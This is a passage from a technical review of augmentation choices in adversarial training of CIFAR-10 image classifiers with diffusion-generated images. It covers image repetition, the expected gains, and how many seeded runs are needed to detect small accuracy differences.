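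CutMix would need to be adapted to Huang, Chen and Lin's method, because their diffusion model takes an image and its class as input, and a CutMix image has two classes. One option is to compute the teacher's features with the class that covers more of the image, and another is to leave mixed images out of the extra loss term.

### How often each image repeats

Augmentation has most to offer when the network sees the same image many times. On CIFAR-10, where an epoch is 50,000 images, a run of E epochs with a real share r and G generated images gives

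views per real image = r · E

views per generated image = (1 − r) · 50,000 · E / G

The next table shows the results of these formulas for the main runs. The last row is for a model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained without real images.

| Run | Real share | Images drawn | Views per generated image | Views per real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million images, WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 30% | 20 million | 14 | 120 |
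| 20 million images, WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20% | 120 million | 4.8 | 480 |
| 50 million images, WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 20% | 100 million | 1.6 | 400 |
| 300 million images, WRN-94-16, 10,000 epochs | 12.5% | 500 million | 1.5 | 1,250 |
| 50 million images, ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 20% | 500 million | 8 | 2,000 |
| 300 million images, no real images | 0% | 300 million | 1 | – |

In Gowal and colleagues' DDPM run, each generated image appears less than once on average, because training draws only 100 million images over 2,000 epochs and some of those are real.

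According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues drew images with replacement, so the number of views would vary from image to image. With 1.6 views on average, about a fifth of the 50 million generated images (e^−1.6, or 20%) would never appear, and nearly half would appear at least twice.

Even the default augmentation makes exact repeats of generated images rare. Pad-and-crop with flips has 162 possible outcomes, so two views of one image are identical less than 1% of the time. A real image seen 400 times goes through about 148 of these outcomes, most of them more than once. In the ViT-L/2 run, each outcome for a real image comes up about 12 times. The default therefore runs out of new versions of the real images long before training ends, but produces only a few of the possible versions of each generated image.

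This repetition does not cause robust overfitting. In Wang and colleagues' 2,400-epoch run, robust accuracy was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the end. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and tested the last checkpoint. If repetition has a drawback in these runs, it is that the network learns little from the later views.

### The possible gain from less repetition

The model trained without real images used each image only once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, higher than the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. Augmentation could still change what that network learns from each image, but it had no repetition to reduce.

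For runs with some repetition, a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their experiments gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes on datasets of up to 100 million generated images, with each image appearing essentially once, and modelled the loss under attack as

L = A / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and A is a constant. B′ and E′ depend on image quality as measured by FID. For EDM images, the fitted values give a B′ of about 7.4. Lowering the loss by 0.01 raises accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack by about 0.75 points.

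Suppose that, without augmentation, the network learned nothing from seeing an image a second time, and that augmentation could make the repeat as useful as a new image. The WRN-70-16 run with 50 million generated images draws from them 80 million times, so augmentation would effectively raise D from 50 million to 80 million. The middle term would fall from 0.125 to 0.113, a gain of about 1 point. In the WRN-94-16 run, D would rise from 300 million to about 438 million, a gain of half a point.

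The true gain should be well below these figures, because the network still learns from seeing an image a second time, and an edited copy is less useful than a new image. Bartoldson and colleagues found no notable difference between runs that occasionally repeated an image and runs that did not. With ViT-L/2, extending training from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs on the same 50 million images added 2.8 points, so even later views of an image helped.

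Generating more images is also a more direct remedy. Wang and colleagues sampled 5 million images in 10.92 hours on four A100 GPUs, or about 9 GPU-hours per million. Replacing the 30 million repeated draws in the WRN-70-16 run with new images would take about 260 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the roughly 2,650 GPU-hours needed for the training run itself. Pad-and-crop with flips is a sensible default for the generated part of a large training set, and any spare computation is probably better used to sample more images than to test stronger augmentations.

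### Augmenting only the real images

Unlike generated images, real images cannot be sampled in greater numbers, and each one repeats more often as the recipes grow, from 120 views with 1 million generated images to 2,000 in the ViT-L/2 run. Applying a stronger augmentation only to the real images would give the network new versions of them. At least 80% of the batch would not receive that augmentation, which should limit the strain on the network's capacity.

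The benefit depends on how much the real images still contribute. Wu and colleagues varied the real share for ViT-B/2 over 1,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, measuring robust accuracy with PGD-40:

| Real share | Views per real image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 500 | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 20% | 200 | 94.17% | 73.52% |
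| 10% | 100 | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 0% | – | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Using 20% real images, the usual choice in large runs, did no better than using none. The best share, 10%, led by only 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in single runs. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on WRN-28-10 with 5 million images, where cutting the share of real images from 30% to 20% raised robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.20 points in three pairs of runs.

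These results could mean that the real images hardly matter any more. The generator learned from the same 50,000 images, so its output may already contain most of the information in them. If so, augmenting the real images would change little, and dropping them would be simpler.

The other reading is that real images lose their value because they repeat so often. In a large run, a fifth of the computation goes to real images that the network has already seen hundreds of times. If augmentation kept these images informative, a larger share of real images might become worthwhile. Testing this would require varying the augmentation and the real share together, since a share tuned for heavily repeated images may be too low for augmented ones.

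Wang et al., Bartoldson et al., Wu et al. and Huang et al. report no run that augments only the real images. The comparison of five augmentations doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't specify which images each one changed.

Cutout and IDBH are the safest augmentations to try first, since neither clearly lowered robust accuracy with 1 million images. IDBH has the further advantage that its Cropshift step produces far more than 162 versions of a picture. CutMix is also an option if real images are paired only with each other. The gain on CIFAR-10 is likely to be a few tenths of a point, because the real images add little now. It could be larger on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 real images per class and on which CutMix has a better record.

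### Augmentation in training the generator

A recipe that uses only crops and flips for the classifier may still depend on augmentation used to train the image generator. EDM's CIFAR-10 model is understood to have been trained on augmented images, although Wang and colleagues, who used the released model, do not discuss this.

A generator learns to reproduce its training images, so if it is trained on rotated pictures, it will produce rotated pictures. Augmentation does not pose this risk for a classifier. The usual solution is to give the generator a description of each edit as an extra input during training, then set that input to "no edit" when sampling. The generator can then learn from many versions of each training image and still produce ordinary pictures.

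If EDM's model was trained in this way, comparisons between augmentation and generation overstate the benefit of generation, because some of the gain from EDM images would come from augmentation that helped the generator learn from 50,000 pictures without memorising them. The results of Wang and colleagues also wouldn't show that augmentation has become useless, since it may have helped more in training the generator than in training the classifier. Huang, Chen and Lin use the same EDM model as a teacher, so any benefit from augmentation in the generator's training would reach their classifier through the teacher's features as well as the generated images.

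The size of this effect is unknown, but the link between image quality and robustness allows a rough estimate. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps from 10 to 20, FID improved from 2.48 to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose by 0.54 points. At the same ratio, if augmentation improved the generator's FID by 0.3, robust accuracy would rise by about a quarter of a point. That is similar to the differences between augmentations in the classifier's own training. Measuring the effect directly would require training one generator with augmentation and one without, then training a classifier on the images from each.

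Augmenting the generator's training images matters most for people working with a new dataset, who have to train a generator instead of downloading one. With few training images, the generator is the part of the pipeline most likely to memorise them, and augmenting the classifier's inputs can't restore variety that the generator never learned. The augmentations must also suit the data. Without an extra input indicating which images were mirrored, a generator trained on mirrored house numbers would produce mirrored digits and label them as real ones.

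## Testing an augmentation in a new training run

Published comparisons cover only a few combinations of dataset, network and threat model, so anyone using a different combination has to test the augmentation themselves. When training includes a million generated images, augmentations usually change robust accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, and chance can produce a difference almost that large.

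### Setting up the comparison

Pad-and-crop with flips is the baseline. The network, loss, real share, generated images, batch size, number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and training attack all stay fixed, so that every run sees the same number of images. The procedure is:

1. Train four versions of the recipe: the baseline, then the candidate augmentation on real images only, on generated images only, and on both.
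2. In every run, keep weight averages at several decay rates, such as 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999.
3. Repeat each version with at least three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the images.
4. Choose the decay rate for each version on held-out images.
5. Run AutoAttack on the full test set for every run, and save the outcome for each image.

The decay rate of the weight average has to vary with the augmentation because CutMix and pad-and-crop did best at different rates without generated images. Weight averages don't affect training, so keeping an extra one only takes more memory, about 0.14 gigabytes for WRN-28-10. The same decay rate averages over four times as many epochs with a batch size of 2,048 as with 512.

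In this two-by-two design, every run helps to measure both effects. The effect of augmenting real images is the average of two differences, one measured with plain generated images and one with augmented ones. With three runs per version, this compares six runs with six others, and the same twelve runs also measure the effect of augmenting generated images. The estimate of how much the two effects depend on each other is less precise, with twice the standard deviation. If the augmentation being tested is CutMix and only one pool is augmented, the images mixed together must both come from that pool.

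It can help to test an augmentation separately on real and generated images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) used the 1 million EDM images of Wang and colleagues in ordinary training to improve resistance to noise, blur and similar damage. Their main augmentation repaints an image in the style of a painting. On CIFAR, it worked best when they applied it more often to generated images than to real ones. The best share of generated images was also lower with strong augmentation, so an augmentation that performs best at one share of real images is worth testing again at other shares.

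Giving two versions the same seed does little to make the comparison more precise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. A tiny change in the initial weights can make runs vary as much as they would with different seeds, so two versions that start identically soon diverge.

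### How large a difference to trust

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 five times with 1 million EDM images. The standard deviation across runs was 0.12 points for robust accuracy and 0.15 for clean accuracy. The difference in robust accuracy between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.12, or about 0.17 points. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points, which is 3.2 times that standard deviation and probably a real effect. IDBH's drop of 0.11 points is indistinguishable from zero, and RandAugment's drop of 0.23 points could also be due to chance.

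The CutMix result is less certain than that ratio suggests, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.07 to 0.34 points. At 0.34, CutMix's loss would be barely larger than one standard deviation of the difference. Testing five augmentations against one baseline also gives five chances of a false alarm. Even if none of them had any effect, a 5% threshold would flag at least one up to 23% of the time.

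The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = 7.85 · (σ_A² + σ_B²) / Δ²

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two versions, and Δ is the true difference between them. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With σ = 0.12 for both versions and a true difference of 0.2 points, n is 5.7, so each version needs six runs. Seven is safer, because the estimate of σ comes from the same few runs.

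The table applies the formula to the spreads that Wang and colleagues; Huang, Chen and Lin; and Rebuffi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. Where the formula gives one run, two are still needed to see any spread.

| Setup | Standard deviation | Runs to detect 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million EDM images | 0.12 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million EDM images, diffusion model as teacher | 0.18 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
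| WRN-34-10, no generated images, diffusion model as teacher | 0.20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| WRN-28-10, no generated images | 0.39 pad-and-crop, 0.24 CutMix | 42 | 7 | 2 |

Huang, Chen and Lin also report standard deviations for WRN-28-10 of 0.04 points with 1 million images and 0.03 points with 20 million. Planning around such small values is risky because a standard deviation calculated from three runs, for example, can be six times too low.

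The two versions may also differ in how much their results vary between runs. In Jordan's experiments, removing augmentation lowered clean accuracy to the same level as removing 80% of the training images, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation.

Detecting small effects is expensive. At the speed that Wang and colleagues report, twelve 400-epoch runs of WRN-28-10 take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

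### Error from the test and validation images

Because the test images are a sample, a robust accuracy of p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At 63%, that is about 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 test images and 1.5 points on a validation set of 1,024.

The error in comparing two models is smaller when both are tested on the same images, because an image that both misclassify under attack lowers both scores equally. Only images that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't affect the difference between the scores. If, out of n images, the first model alone is correct on b and the second alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

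CutMix's loss of 0.54 points amounts to 54 images. If the two networks disagreed on 600 images, the standard error would be 0.24 points, compared with 0.68 if the scores were treated as independent. The three CutMix snapshots of Rebuffi and colleagues disagreed more, on at least 1,776 images per pair on average. With 1,776 disagreements, the standard error would be 0.42 points, and a loss of 54 images might not recur on a new test set. Total scores don't show how many images two networks disagree on, so it is worth saving the outcome for each image.

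In ordinary training, most of the variation between runs is also noise from the finite test set. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. Jordan trained another small network 60,000 times and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, with a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

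Each run makes its errors almost independently, so the variance of test accuracy is close to

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing. More seeds average out this noise, but they can't correct for a test set that happens to suit one augmentation.

Robustness may vary more across seeds than clean accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which counts only images for which a program can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. The standard deviation of certified robustness across ten seeds was 28.8%, and seeds that did well on one set of test images often did well on another. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack has been far more stable, but a new setup still needs its own estimate of the variation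 across seeds.

Validation accuracy can also be misleading if the generator was trained on the validation images. Siedel and colleagues found that this inflated validation accuracy and led them to overestimate the best share of generated images. Setting the validation images aside before training the generator avoids the problem. Anyone who downloads a generator trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could instead use half of the test set to choose settings and the other half for the final comparison.

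### Reporting the better of two models

Rebuffi and colleagues reported the better of two models for each setting. If they chose it by test score, the reported score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Given the spread of the EDM runs, that is 0.07 points. Without generated images, it is 0.22 points for pad-and-crop and 0.14 for CutMix, so choosing models this way would slightly favour pad-and-crop. Reporting the best of three models raises the bias to 0.85 standard deviations.

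Rebuffi and colleagues avoided most of this bias by using validation images to choose between their two models. But if robust accuracy behaves as clean accuracy did in Jordan's experiments, choosing the better one hardly improves the model. Jordan's runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Reporting the mean of both models is a better use of the second run, since averaging reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2.

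Tuning creates the same bias on a larger scale. If someone tries twelve strengths of RandAugment and all are equally good, the best validation score will still be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The best-scoring setting therefore needs to be rerun with new seeds, and only those runs should count in the comparison with the baseline.

### Signs of failure and their remedies

A fall in robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the last one usually means the training images have too little variety. The first remedy is to add more generated images if the generator is good, or to use CutMix or IDBH with weight averaging if it is not. Changing the training recipe may also help. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a model trained with IDBH lost about 0.7 points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint, while a model trained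 with the paper's own recipe and the same augmentation lost none.

The opposite failure is underfitting, which lowers robust accuracy on the training images. The measurement should use unaugmented images, because augmented ones are harder to classify and would make any strong augmentation look bad. The warning sign is lower accuracy than the baseline on both training and test images. Low training accuracy alone is not a concern, since in Wang and colleagues' experiments it fell as they added generated images, while test accuracy rose. According to *AROID* (2023), an augmentation too hard for the network still reduces overfitting, so a smaller drop in test accuracy late in training can hide underfitting.

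A weaker augmentation, fewer augmented images, longer training or a larger network can reduce underfitting. So can switching the augmentation off before training ends. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) reports that, in ordinary training, doing so at the right time sometimes made a harmful augmentation useful. Testing this takes little compute, because several short runs can continue from one saved checkpoint.

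Sometimes clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy stays flat, as when Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to DDPM images on WRN-28-10. The augmentation is then worth keeping only if the baseline can't reach the same clean accuracy, without losing robust accuracy, by lowering the TRADES coefficient β. With 1 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues lowered β from 5 to 2, which raised clean accuracy by 1.34 points but reduced robust accuracy by 1.03 points. An augmentation that gave the same clean gain without reducing robust accuracy would be an improvement. If robust accuracy is the goal, raising β in the augmented run might trade some of the clean gain for robust accuracy.

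A gain under PGD can also disappear under AutoAttack. Comparing the gap between the two scores with the baseline's gap can help detect this. In the EDM comparison, the gap was wider with CutMix than in the baseline.

The first two attacks in AutoAttack are usually enough for screening candidates. Rebuffi and colleagues published stage-by-stage scores for ten models, and for nine of them the last two attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.02 points. The final comparison should still use all four attacks. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, so a PGD score below the AutoAttack score suggests a mistake. Wang and colleagues, for example, list 57.33% under PGD-40 and 57.78% under AutoAttack for the images they made with 5 sampling steps.

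### Choosing for a small model with one million images

For a WRN-28-10 or smaller network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with 1 million EDM images available, the best choice is pad-and-crop with flips, without an augmentation search. None of the five published alternatives improved robust accuracy, and confirming a gain of 0.2 points would take at least twelve runs.

Using a larger set of generated images improves robustness more than adding an augmentation does, and takes less effort. In the 400-epoch runs of Wang and colleagues, replacing 1 million selected images with 5 million unselected ones raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points without extra training time. If the 1 million images were selected from 5 million, no more need to be generated.

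If computing time remains, Cutout or IDBH applied only to the real images is a reasonable candidate to test. The number of runs should be fixed in advance, because adding runs until the candidate scores higher makes a false positive more likely.

Under ℓ2 or on CIFAR-100, the choice changes to CutMix, which gained 1.3 to 1.6 points there on WRN-28-10 with DDPM images. Two or three runs per version would clearly show an effect that large if the spread between runs is similar to that on CIFAR-10. If CutMix is no better than the baseline after those runs, it is probably not worth pursuing.

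### Choosing for a dataset without a good generator

If the dataset has 50,000 small photographs of single objects and no good generator is available, CutMix is the first choice for a wide network, with a decay rate of 0.999 and about 400 epochs. The expected gain is about 3 points if the data resemble CIFAR-10, so two runs per version are enough to confirm it. IDBH is a better fit for a small network or a dataset of digits, with its strength tuned to the network.

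RandAugment is also worth testing if some classes have far fewer images than others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports that it made a ResNet-18 more robust on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Contrast was the only operation that helped when used alone. Solarize and two others were clearly harmful alone but still contributed to the gain as part of the mix. Rebuffi and colleagues had better results without Solarize, Invert and Posterize on the ordinary dataset, but with unequal classes the full list is worth testing before removing any operations.

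A weak generator may still be useful as a second step. Even blurry Gaussian images improved Gowal and colleagues' pad-and-crop baseline, but they worked best with a much higher share of real images than the usual 30%, so that share should be tuned separately. It isn't known whether weak images still help once CutMix is in place, but two to four runs per version should be enough to detect a gain of half a point to a point.

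A small test set makes small differences between augmentations hard to detect. With 2,000 test images and robust accuracy near 55%, each score has a standard error of 1.1 points. If two models disagree on a tenth of the images, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of 0.7 points. CutMix's 3-point gain over pad-and-crop would be detectable, but a half-point difference between CutMix and RandAugment would not, and running more seeds would only partly help.
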